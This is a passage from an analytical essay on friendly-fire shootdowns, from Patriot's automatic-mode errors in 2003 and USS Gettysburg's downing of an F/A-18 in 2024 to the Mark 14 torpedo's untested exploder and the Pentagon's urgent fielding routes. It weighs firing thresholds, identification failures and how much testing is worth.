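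The British account describes a crew that chose to fire, so automatic mode may have played no direct part. Commanders still worried about automatic mode and told batteries to switch their launchers from ready to standby, while leaving the computer in that mode. Hawley thinks they wanted a "second look" before each shot.

Two days after a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, another Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf, and the pilot fired at the battery, according to AP's *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The pilot had apparently mistaken it for an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt. The pilot used an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the first crew had mistaken the Tornado for.

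### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

White's F/A-18 was one of two flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot interceptor hit it near Karbala. US Central Command, which ran the war, released a summary of its investigation more than 20 months later. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the findings, which differ from Hawley's account on the most important point, whether anyone meant to fire.

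| | Central Command's summary, in The Washington Post | Hawley's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the crews saw | The jet, which two batteries and a command centre took for an Iraqi missile | A false missile track that came from electromagnetic interference |
| The command centre's order | Launch two missiles | "Bring your launchers to ready" |
| What the order meant | Fire | Prepare to fire |
| What caused the launch | A human decision | Automatic mode, as soon as a launcher was ready |

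In Hawley's account, the officer directing the battle either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The standby order had been a precaution, but it meant that the command "ready" would make the batteries fire. The interceptor, a new type that used its own radar seeker to find and hit a target, flew towards a missile that did not exist and hit White's jet instead. Hawley believes that the crew never knew for certain what they had hit.

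According to Central Command's summary, a battery reported a missile and the command centre accepted the report. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, detected what seemed to be the same missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The summary does not explain how they all mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

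*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) offers a possible explanation. When Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track. If this happened near Karbala, the second report did not independently confirm the first, because the radars had jointly produced the false track. Two independent observations that each favour a missile by 20 to 1 together favour it by 400 to 1, but if both come from the same interference, the second adds almost no evidence.

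This could explain why the operators became so sure, but it does not show whether the command centre ordered a launch. Hawley's team had read the Army's investigation documents, and his version explains the false track, which Central Command did not. But he published it fourteen years after the event, and in 2007 he had written only that the computer misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. His later account seems more likely to be right, though the evidence that could confirm it is still classified.

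If Central Command was right that people approved the shot, human approval was not a sufficient safeguard. But Hawley says nobody approved it, in which case a clearer switch to semi-automatic mode might have saved White's life. Hawley adds that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for not stopping the interceptor in flight, a recommendation Hawley considered unfair. Central Command said it would not discipline anyone.

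### Two shootdowns in eleven engagements or 41,000 sorties

The Army considered the fratricide rate of 18 percent, or two in 11 engagements, unacceptable. Hawley reports that this rate prompted the general in charge of the air defence school to ask for help. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent, but this includes the F-16's attack on a Patriot battery, which was not a Patriot error.

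Two shootdowns in about 41,000 sorties is a much lower rate, but two events are too few to estimate it precisely. By a standard statistical calculation, the underlying risk could have been anywhere from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700. Because Patriot had only nine real missiles to shoot at, a single fratricide would have made the rate per engagement 10 percent.

Neither rate shows how much Patriot contributed to the coalition's losses. The Ministry of Defence noted that the Tornado was the only aircraft the Royal Air Force lost in the war. Patriot killed three friendly aircrew, while Iraq's ballistic missiles killed nobody. Patriot deserves some of the credit for the lack of missile deaths. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of its nine attempts to intercept missiles succeeded and that the ninth probably did. These missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did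 not break up in flight.

Patriot did miss two Iraqi cruise missiles that flew too low for its radar, according to a report by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group, cited in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003). One landed outside an American camp in Kuwait on 20 March and the other just off the shore of Kuwait City. As at Dhahran, greater readiness to fire would not have helped, because the crews had no target.

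Patriot could probably have killed fewer friendly aircrew without letting more ballistic missiles through. It could still have engaged ballistic missiles with a narrower description of anti-radiation missiles and with the missing IFF codes loaded. The narrower description carried some risk, since Iraq might have had a weapon that nobody expected. A supporter of the low threshold could argue that stopping nine missiles justified three deaths, since a single Scud had killed 28 people in 1991, but that argument depends on the deaths having been necessary.

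### Why the Air Force could tighten control

After White's death, Lieutenant General T. Michael Moseley, who commanded the air campaign, told reporters that the coalition had taken every measure to avoid such incidents but could not always eliminate them under battlefield conditions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated*. However, the Air Force still had another measure available, and it withdrew the batteries' authority to fire.

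Hawley thinks the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission to fire. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, but "luckily" Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction caused no missed threats.

The Air Force could not have been sure of that when it decided. If Patriot fired no more after 2 April, all nine engagements of real missiles happened in the first two weeks. At the same rate, Iraq would have launched about ten more during the rest of the 30-day campaign. Commanders may have had intelligence that gave them good reason to expect fewer launches as coalition troops advanced, but without it they were seriously risking the lives of people on the ground.

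The low rate of attack probably made that risk easier to accept. With nine missiles in two weeks spread over about 60 batteries, most crews would never see one, while friendly aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties a day. The Air Force probably would not have imposed the same rule during a heavy attack, when one delayed approval could have killed dozens of people. But one case is not enough to prove that the low rate made the tightening possible.

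Another possible explanation is who would be held responsible for the losses. The Air Force directed the coalition's air operations and would answer for the next pilot a Patriot killed. The Army's soldiers would have been the most likely victims of a missile that got through. Moving the decision to the Air Force may therefore have changed how commanders weighed the two errors, even if their estimate of the danger stayed the same. The restriction was still in place in 2017, which fits both explanations, because missiles were scarce and pilots were still the Air Force's concern.

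For a more lasting solution, the Defense Science Board recommended fixing the encrypted IFF system, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control over each engagement. It also expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft attacking at the same time. Heavier attacks would leave operators less time to use the extra control but would not make better identification less practical, so identification was the safer investment.

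### The errors that came back

The Army accepted that the computer could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's labels. It also developed software to fix many of the problems from 2003 and tried out a larger command post for each battalion, because two people in a van no longer seemed enough to run an engagement.

Hawley's team watched a unit train for the test of this software from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The unit completed its scheduled training without reaching the required standard. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

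The Army's response to the mistakes found in testing is more revealing than the mistakes themselves, since tests are meant to find mistakes. When officials asked for permission to release the software conditionally, their request included what Hawley calls the usual "all is well with the system" comments and mostly ignored the human errors and poor training. They may have judged the new version safer than the one in the field, in which case holding it back could also have led to deaths. But they could have made that argument and still reported the errors in full.

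By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training but had not made it much longer. Hawley thought the training still fell short of what research on expertise recommends for such a complex job. Soldiers also moved to other posts before they could become expert at running an air battle. The restriction on firing had lasted fourteen years, but the Army had not finished the slower, more expensive work of building expert crews. Such a restriction has few drawbacks in peacetime, and it may have made the weaknesses in training seem less urgent.

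### Training or procurement

Ding, a political scientist, thinks that explanations centred on crews miss an earlier cause, the "waterfall" method of buying software. The military fixes its requirements at the start, and contractors then design, build and test the product in sequence. Soldiers first try the system near the end, when changing the basic design would be slow and expensive. Ding argues that this produces confusing displays, hides faults that users would have noticed, and leaves known faults in place. He thinks more experienced crews would not have helped much in 2003, because they would still have had very little time or information with which to overrule the computer.

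Hawley agrees with much of this. He too complains of an "irreversible waterfall" and warns against blaming operators too much. But he gives more weight to what the Army did with the finished weapon. It told crews to trust Patriot, shortened their training and did not pass on the test results. Although crews couldn't redesign the software, they could have learned that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft as missiles.

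The Tornado case partly supports both of them. The overly broad description of anti-radiation missiles fits Ding's argument, since developers had written it without the coming war in mind. But the jet's broken transponder, the battery's missing communications equipment and a return route that ignored the positions of Patriot batteries had nothing to do with how the Army bought Patriot's software. Ding also attributes the poor IFF performance to technology from Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor. In its public summary, the Defense Science Board describes a wider failure of the military's encrypted IFF and does not blame the company.

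Dhahran, which Ding also uses as evidence, fits his theory less well than it first appears. The developers did misunderstand how soldiers used Patriot, but they released a correction five days after they received the Israeli data. The correction took another ten days to reach the battery, and a clear message about restarting the computer would have been enough until it arrived.

The strongest objection to an explanation based on procurement alone is how quickly the Army changed Patriot in 1990 and 1991. It adapted the system to a faster missile in less than a week and changed the software six times during the conflict, according to GAO. The comparison is not exact, because adjusting for a faster Scud was probably easier than making the system distinguish every jet from every missile. But limiting its list of threats to those Iraq possessed seems unlikely to have required ten years. In 1990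 the Army expected Scuds to start killing its soldiers within months, whereas the aircraft misidentified over the following decade were in tests, and no one died from such errors until 2003.

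## Aircraft shot down by mistake, 2022 to 2026

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, nearly killing four airmen. Faulty identification equipment contributed to the error, as it had to the loss of the Tornado in 2003. The Navy redacted much of its investigation, but the published part shows how a crew under attack came to fire on friendly aircraft and which risks the Navy had taken beforehand.

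### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

From late 2023 the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, attacked ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones. Seck, in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports more than 200 attempted attacks on the US Navy by December 2024. The carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts joined the fight in the middle of that month. The cruiser Gettysburg, the escort in charge of the group's air defence, arrived on the 18th. Three days later the group launched its first strikes on Yemen, and the Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* says the carrier group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that more drones were reported in the air.

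The American jets were returning to the carrier at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December (already 22 December in the Red Sea) when Gettysburg fired an SM-2 anti-aircraft missile at an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft. Its two crew members saw the launch and thought the missile was meant for a Houthi target until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered both. About a minute later, the ship fired at a second F/A-18F, which had recently taken fuel from the first. Its pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile burned out and passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet. The crew in Gettysburg's control room had also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

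Accounts differ on what saved the second jet. AP reported that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, while the aircrew said it flew past them and exploded in the water. Both could be true if someone on the ship cut off the missile's guidance. In that case, a late correction saved two lives, and the pilot's manoeuvre may have mattered less than it seemed at the time.

Gettysburg carried a later version of Aegis, the combat system Vincennes had in 1988. Aegis tracked the jets, the control-room team mistook them for cruise missiles, and the captain decided to fire. Investigators treated both launches as human decisions. But almost everything that should have identified the aircraft to the captain had failed or was missing, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation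 on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

| Source of information | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| IFF | Failed on and off during the deployment, sometimes showing out-of-date replies; not working at the time of the shots |
| Link 16, a radio network for sharing positions | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours earlier that evening |
| The ship's main radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
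| An E-2D radar aircraft overhead | Trouble with its own radar |
| The flight plan | The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes, and its team did not understand when the jets would return |

A new team was also taking over in the control room as the jets came back, and nobody had told it that the IFF was down. In the earlier example, an aircraft's silence favoured "hostile" by 20 to 1. When the ship's own equipment is broken, every aircraft seems silent, so the ratio falls to 1 to 1 and silence is no longer evidence either way. A team that thinks its equipment is working will still treat silence as strong evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

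According to Seck, observers on the cruiser also wrongly thought that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, anything still flying towards the ships would almost certainly have been hostile, and the crew would have needed very little further evidence to justify firing. Given both beliefs, a captain who cared as much about American pilots as about the ship could have followed the firing formula correctly and still shot at them. The shootdown could therefore have happened without anyone lowering the firing threshold that night.

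### The Navy's verdict

Despite the broken equipment, the investigators called the incident preventable and the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent it but failed to give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. The investigators also thought the crew had trusted the ship's technology too much. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* extends this criticism up and down the chain of command.

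In the minutes after the first launch, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled a missile. Then someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the group's battle watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

The investigation's finding that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot seems harsh, because the two launches came within about a minute of each other. An admiral who first learned of the problem from the radio call would have had only seconds to understand it and get an order to the cruiser. But the admiral had the preceding weeks to find out that the group's main air defence ship could not reliably identify friendly aircraft.

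In 1988 the Navy found that the captain of the Vincennes had acted prudently. Comparing the two verdicts does not cleanly measure how the Navy's tolerance changed, because Gettysburg's captain, unlike the Vincennes's, was not in a gunfight, and he fired at the carrier's own jets near the carrier. A navy also has obvious reasons to be stricter about errors that hit its own pilots than about errors that hit foreign passengers. The later investigation covered a much longer period, examining months of training as well as the final minutes, and it acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond the captain's control, had constrained his choice.

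### Risks the Navy had already taken

Before the deployment, the Navy cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days because there were too few refuelling ships on the American East Coast. A member of the group told investigators that they ticked off one item after another, with no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. The cruiser Gettysburg and the Truman were then apart for nearly 60 percent of their time under way. Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

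The Navy shortened the exercise because it had too few refuelling ships, not because of enemy fire, so this is poor evidence that wartime pressure made it careless. Its decision to send the group into combat anyway is better evidence. Commanders knew how little the ships had trained together, and people aboard knew that the IFF kept failing, although reports of the failures were not properly passed up the chain of command.

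The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess "the total risk accumulated" in the group. This suggests that officials accepted each weakness separately without considering what would happen if they coincided. IFF, Link 16 and the radar aircraft back each other up, so any one of them can fail for weeks without a friendly aircraft being hit, and the crew can take that as proof that it is coping. The Navy tolerated known faults, but it is harder to say whether it tolerated the resulting chance of shooting down its own jets, because apparently nobody had worked out that chance.

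The Navy later found that the IFF fault also affected ships other than Gettysburg, including some that were not cruisers. More than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the fighting. By December 2025 it had spent over $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. It valued another F/A-18F, which the Truman lost in a landing accident, at $60 million. If repairs to the whole fleet cost less than one jet, the Navy could have afforded them before the shootdown, provided it knew what to repair. Navy officials praised the contractors for fixing the software quickly, which makes it seem less likely that the earlier delay was technically necessary.

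The published changes should improve the evidence a captain has, but none requires the captain to have more before firing. The redacted passages may contain a stricter rule, but the Navy had good reason to avoid one because missiles were still arriving from Yemen.

The consequences for the captain are less clear. Seck writes that the Navy relieved him in January 2025, while The Washington Times describes him as leaving after a standard two-year tour. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had held people accountable and that he felt no obligation to publish the results. Withholding the results protects the individuals, but other captains cannot tell what consequences they would face for a mistaken shot, as they could after the Stark and Vincennes incidents. Some of the airmen's accounts appeared on social media, and investigators found that these airmen were upset because they saw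 no action to prevent a repeat.

### The German frigate Hessen, February 2024

Ten months before the Gettysburg shootdown, a German warship made a similar mistake in the same sea. The frigate Hessen had just arrived to protect merchant ships for Operation Aspides, a European Union mission, when its crew detected a drone they could not identify. They fired two SM-2 missiles at it, and both missed.

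A German frigate in the Red Sea mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 Reaper that was flying without its transponder on. The frigate's crew had first asked nearby allies about the drone, according to Sprenger's *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (2024). The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone Over the Red* reports that this contact "didn't work" and that the German mission operated outside the American-led force's command and communications structure. A US official dated the incident to 27 February, while B2's *German dumpling in the Red Sea. An American drone targeted* (2024) gives 26 February.

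After radar detected the drone, the crew decided to shoot, knowing that they had not identified it. A German spokesman said it had been unclear whether the drone could be dangerous. This is more direct evidence of a low firing threshold than the Gettysburg case, where the team was wrongly convinced it was looking at missiles. A low threshold may still have been right, because a Reaper has no crew aboard and a Houthi drone could have killed sailors on the frigate or on a merchant ship. On 27 February Germany's defence minister confirmed that the Hessen had separately destroyed two hostile drones.

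The American drone's operators had removed the easiest way to recognise it, presumably to make it harder for the Houthis to find. That choice shifts risk from one error to another, as a rule of engagement does, and the frigate's crew had no say in it. US and EU officials began a joint review to keep aircraft and ships out of each other's way.

The missiles missed for technical reasons, so a count of aircraft lost would omit this case. It would also count the Gettysburg incident as one error, although the cruiser fired at two jets and targeted a third. Because whether a missile hits depends on the missile and on luck, the number of friendly aircraft a force fires at is a better guide to its tolerance for error than the number it destroys. However, navies seldom publish their misses.

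### Kuwait, March 2026

The largest of these incidents is one of the least informative about automation. In March 2026, early in the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistook three US F-15E fighters for enemies and shot them down over Kuwait. Later reports said that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot was responsible, though initial accounts had blamed Kuwait's air defences, which suggested a repeat of the Patriot errors of 2003.

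In December 2026 Frank still gave the first version, attributing the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. The difference matters because a fighter pilot relies on radar and self-guiding missiles but normally chooses the target and fires, whereas a battery in automatic mode does both itself. If the later reports are right, the main questions are what the pilot expected to see, what controllers on the ground had told him, and whether the jets' IFF replies reached him.

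The three losses may also not have been three separate misjudgements. A pilot who has decided that a formation is hostile will carry that belief from one aircraft to the next, much as the Gettysburg team did. A Kuwaiti pilot's mistake is weak evidence of the errors the United States would accept. The more relevant evidence is that American commanders had chosen to fly through an ally's airspace while that ally was expecting an attack.

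### Hormuz and "incorrect targeting"

On 4 December 2026, more than nine months into the same conflict, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, off the coast of Oman. The pilot ejected and survived. Iranian officials soon claimed that another American aircraft was responsible. Two days later, US Central Command agreed. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) describes this as the military's first public explanation.

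Central Command's preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Central Command said Iran's Revolutionary Guard had just launched several drones and missiles towards American forces and commercial ships. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, notes that a full investigation was under way and that it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16. Officials had not identified the other aircraft or said whether it fired. The ejection does not show that the jet was hit, since the crew of the first jet over the Red Sea ejected before the missile reached them. Until the military releases more information, outsiders cannot tell whether a computer misclassified the F-16, a pilot misread a display, or a controller passed on the wrong target.

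The Pentagon announced its change of term on the same day. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, argued that there is nothing friendly about friendly fire and that the department owed its troops "the most accurate terminology". In that phrase, "friendly" identifies whose side the shooter was on. "Incorrect targeting" drops that information, and in ordinary English it could equally describe a missile hitting a hospital or an F-16. The official definition excludes the hospital strike, so the term is likely to confuse anyone who hasn't read the definition.

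Raw Story, a partisan outlet, reported in *Pentagon's bonkers declaration hailed as the death of conservatism* (2026) that critics on the left and right accused the administration of the political correctness it had promised to end. Their complaint was more about hypocrisy than safety. Frank raises the more useful question of whether the change reflects greater precision or a different way of presenting such accidents.

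The military's milder phrase doesn't change what a pilot needs to see before firing, and it is weak evidence that the Pentagon will accept more of these errors. The timing still invites suspicion, because the military introduced the phrase while explaining the loss of a jet. The change could also make new cases harder to compare with old ones if investigators file the new ones under a different heading.

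### Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have fired at far more missiles and drones since 2022 than the US Navy has in the Red Sea, but both governments have strong reasons to hide their errors. Outsiders can be almost certain about one case, fairly confident about another, and unsure about a third.

Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 is the clearest case. On 25 December 2024, the Embraer 190 was approaching Grozny in southern Russia while Russian air defences were responding to Ukrainian drones. After its controls were damaged, the pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea, and it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Kazakh investigators reported in early 2025 that external objects had pierced the aircraft but did not say where the objects came from. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, had already blamed unintended fire from the ground in Russia. President Vladimir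 Putin at first apologised only that the incident had occurred in Russian airspace, but in October 2025 he told Aliyev that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the airliner.

That admission leaves little doubt that Russia fired, since it had no reason to invent it, but the cause is much less certain. Putin mentioned Ukrainian drones and technical faults in the air defence system, both of which make the error look less like a choice. He did not say whether a person had approved the launch, so it is unclear how much automation contributed.

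As with the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down in 2020, the decision to leave the airspace open is more revealing than the decision to fire. Officials let a passenger jet approach a city whose defenders were expecting drones. A crew in that position must quickly choose between the risk of shooting down an airliner and the risk of letting a drone through. Closing the airspace in time removes the first risk. During 2025 Russia repeatedly closed airports when drones approached, which put fewer airliners at risk without requiring crews to fire more slowly. But Russia had used such closures before the crash, and Ukraine was sending more drones, so the crash may not have prompted the 2025 closures.

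Britain's Ministry of Defence judged it highly likely that Russian air defences shot down a Russian Su-35 fighter near Tokmak, in occupied Ukraine, in September 2023. The ministry said that Tokmak often hosted military headquarters and that air defences there were almost certainly at very high readiness because Ukraine kept striking such sites. That would fit the firing formula, since a missed threat can do more harm when the battery is guarding a headquarters. But Britain was supporting Ukraine and did not publish its evidence, so this attribution is less certain than the one for Flight 8243.

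The cause of a Ukrainian F-16 crash on 26 August 2024 remains unresolved. The pilot, Oleksii Mes, died while helping to repel more than 200 Russian missiles and drones, weeks after Ukraine had shown its first F-16s in public. A member of parliament, Mariana Bezuhla, said that a Ukrainian Patriot battery had shot the jet down because of poor coordination. The commander of the air force, Mykola Oleshchuk, condemned her for saying so, and President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him on 30 August. Zelensky did not give the crash as his reason, and the dismissal does not establish its cause. Pilot error, a mechanical fault or debris from a target could also explain the crash.

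If a Patriot did hit the F-16, the case would look much like 2003, with a new kind of friendly aircraft flying among real missiles. It would still not show that Ukraine had accepted too much risk to its own jets, because a force facing 200 weapons in a morning should accept more risk than a force facing nine missiles in a month.

### Greater tolerance or greater exposure

Most of these incidents could have happened even if no force had become more willing to hit its own side. Crews faced more attacks, and friendly aircraft flew amid those attacks for months. If the US Navy had fired once for each of the 200 or so Houthi attempts, Gettysburg's two mistaken launches would be about 1 percent of the Navy's engagements, compared with 18 percent for Patriot in 2003. The real figure could be well above or below that, because some attempts involved several weapons and others probably drew no fire.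 The risk to a pilot per flight would be more informative, but calculating it requires the number of friendly flights near the ships, which the published findings do not include.

Identification has also become harder. Attack drones are cheap and numerous, and some fly at speeds and heights that friendly drones also use.

The evidence that institutions tolerated more error is stronger for decisions made before anyone fired. The US Navy sent the cruiser Gettysburg, which had unreliable IFF, to run air defence for the Truman carrier group after two days of joint exercises. Russia let an airliner fly towards Grozny while its batteries there were firing at drones. The Navy could have kept Gettysburg in port for repairs, but the Truman would have had one fewer escort while the Houthis were attacking. Russia could have closed the airspace around Grozny whenever a drone appeared, but this would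 have stopped much of the region's air travel.

Only the Hessen's crew clearly knew when they fired that they had not identified their target. Even in that case, it is unclear whether Germany had loosened its rules for the mission, because the frigate had only just arrived and there is no earlier period under attack for comparison.

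## Fielding weapons before testing is complete

People aboard the Gettysburg knew that its identification equipment kept failing. With a new weapon, an armed force may not know about such faults, because they only appear when somebody tests or uses the weapon. In the Second World War, for example, US Navy submarines carried the Mark 14 torpedo for nearly two years of fighting before it worked properly.

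### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 torpedo had a secret magnetic exploder, which was designed to detonate the warhead automatically when it detected a steel ship distorting the Earth's magnetic field. Designers at the Navy's torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, wanted the torpedo to pass under a ship and explode beneath the keel, where one warhead could break the ship in two. If the torpedo hit the hull instead, a firing pin would set it off. The exploder could go off with no ship there, a false positive, or fail to go off under an enemy ship, a missed threat.

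Before the war, the Navy barely tested the magnetic exploder and never fired a production model with a live warhead. In 1926 it fired two live torpedoes with an early version of the exploder at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding, and the other sank the target. With one success in two shots, the failure rate could have been anywhere between about 1 and 99 percent. In later trials near the equator, the Navy fired about a hundred torpedoes carrying instruments instead of warheads, which showed how the sensor behaved at different latitudes but not whether a real torpedo would blow up a real ship. The head of the Navy once offered an old destroyer as a target, but only if nobody used a live warhead.

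The Navy had fifteen years of peace in which to test the torpedo's exploder, so urgency did not cause the inadequate testing. A torpedo cost about $10,000, and the Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the Navy's weapons, was reluctant to destroy them in tests. Secrecy also kept the exploder away from the submarine crews who might have found its faults.

Submarine crews discovered the torpedoes' defects in combat rather than in testing. In December 1941 Tyrell Jacobs, the captain of USS Sargo, fired 13 torpedoes in six attacks and sank nothing. After the first one exploded too early, he disconnected the magnetic exploder on his own authority, and he later broke radio silence to question whether the torpedoes worked. Other captains reported torpedoes that ran harmlessly under ships, exploded short of them, or hit them with a clang and failed to explode. The Bureau of Ordnance mostly blamed the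 crews' aim and maintenance.

| Fault | Effect | How the Navy confirmed it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | Passed too far below the ship | Shots through a fishing net, June and July 1942 | Bureau conceded the fault in August 1942 and corrected the depth setting |
| Magnetic exploder unreliable | Exploded early or not at all | Combat reports | Pacific Fleet disconnected it in June 1943 |
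| Firing pin jammed | Duds, mostly on square hits | Shots at a cliff and dropped warheads, August 1943 | New firing pins in autumn 1943 |

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, arranged the first field trials in June 1942. His crew fired torpedoes through a fishing net, and one set to run at 10 feet cut the net at 25. The Bureau of Ordnance objected to his method, so he repeated the trial and got similar results. Under pressure from the head of the Navy, the Bureau then ran its own tests and admitted that the torpedoes ran too deep. The torpedo station at Newport had done its depth tests with a lighter warhead than the one submarines carried.

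More torpedoes exploded early once they ran at the right depth, because the magnetic exploder had more chances to trigger. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarine crews to disconnect it in June 1943. Crews based in Western Australia kept using it for months longer because their new commander, Ralph Christie, had helped to develop it and still believed in it.

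Without the magnetic exploder, detonation depended on the firing pin. In July 1943 USS Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a huge Japanese tanker, most of them after it had stopped dead in the water, and the captain reported 11 duds. Lockwood, by then in Hawaii, had a submarine fire at a cliff until a torpedo failed, and divers recovered it. His staff then dropped warheads from a crane onto a steel plate. When the plate was square to the warhead, seven out of ten failed. The shock of a square hit jammed the pin before it could fire, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail.

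At that failure rate, three square hits on a hulk in peacetime would have had a 97% chance of producing at least one dud. The Navy instead took about 21 months of war to find and fix all three faults, partly because each one hid the next. The Bureau's resistance also delayed the fixes, though it had some reason to doubt the captains' reports. Captains sometimes missed, had an obvious motive to blame the torpedo, and could rarely tell through a periscope why nothing had exploded. The Navy needed the fishing net and crane tests to settle questions that combat reports could not.

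War made the submariners less tolerant of these errors than the Bureau had been in peacetime. A submarine crew risked dozens of lives to get into position for a shot, while the visible cost to the Bureau was the price of a test torpedo. Crews still carried the Mark 14 throughout because they had few alternatives, so they accepted a high error rate in practice while demanding that somebody fix it. Anyone who judged their tolerance only by the weapons they carried would have overestimated it.

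### What a short test can find

The Mark 14 shows the value of running even a few tests, but finding faults is usually harder than that case suggests. If a weapon fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, testers need about 3/*p* trials. That means 29 trials for a fault that occurs one time in ten, and about 300 for one that occurs one time in a hundred. Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties in 2003. A 95 percent chance of seeing an error that rare in ordinary flying would require about 60,000 sorties, more than the whole coalition flew in the first month of the war.

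Testers deliberately create conditions in which errors are likely, such as a broken transponder or two radars interfering with each other. Tests of the Patriot missile system found misclassified tracks before 2003, but the Army did too little in response. A rushed programme usually cuts these trials first because they take the longest to arrange.

Delaying a weapon to test it can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new weapon would save four lives a month, and there is a 20 percent chance that it has a fault that would kill 50 people before anyone corrected it. A six-month test certain to find the fault would save ten lives on average, but 24 would be lost to the delay, so the force should skip it. A two-week test that finds the fault half the time would save five lives on average, and two would be lost to the delay. With these invented numbers, the short test is better than either the long test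 or no test. It would lose this advantage if the fault appeared so rarely that two weeks of testing almost never found it.

### Urgent routes into service

The Pentagon has long had procedures for fielding weapons before full testing. A combatant commander, who runs American operations in a region, can submit a joint urgent operational need when a missing capability could cause deaths or mission failure. Under a 2019 instruction on urgent acquisition, these programmes aim to field something in less than two years, with a shorter assessment instead of the usual sequence of tests. After about a year of use, officials are supposed to review the weapon and decide whether to drop it, keep it for the current conflict or turn it into a regular programme. The Army can also use an urgent release to give a unit equipment that has not yet met all the normal standards, and the receiving command accepts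 the known risks.

Accepting a weapon's risks before testing is complete is an informed decision only if somebody has looked for those risks. A commander can weigh a documented fault against the danger of going without the weapon, but not a fault that the tests never covered. A later review also gives officials a set date for withdrawing a weapon that they accepted only for an emergency.

Urgent fielding can work well. After insurgents in Iraq began firing rockets and mortars at American bases, the Army mounted the Phalanx, an automated gun that the Navy used against missiles, on trailers and had it in Iraq by 2005. Despite the short programme, the Army addressed the false-positive risk by using shells that destroy themselves in the air, so that misses would be less likely to kill people in the surrounding towns.

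Drones have created a similar demand. In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive to speed up the purchase of counter-drone weapons, and a spokesperson for the responsible task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). In November he issued a revised version aimed at the long approval process for fielding the weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The deaths at Tower 22 showed that there is good reason to hurry, but these weapons will share the sky with American drones like the one the Hessen fired at. Checking that a weapon can hit a drone is fairly quick, but checking that its crew will leave friendly drones alone takes longer because other units have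 to take part.

### Directive 3000.09 and its exception

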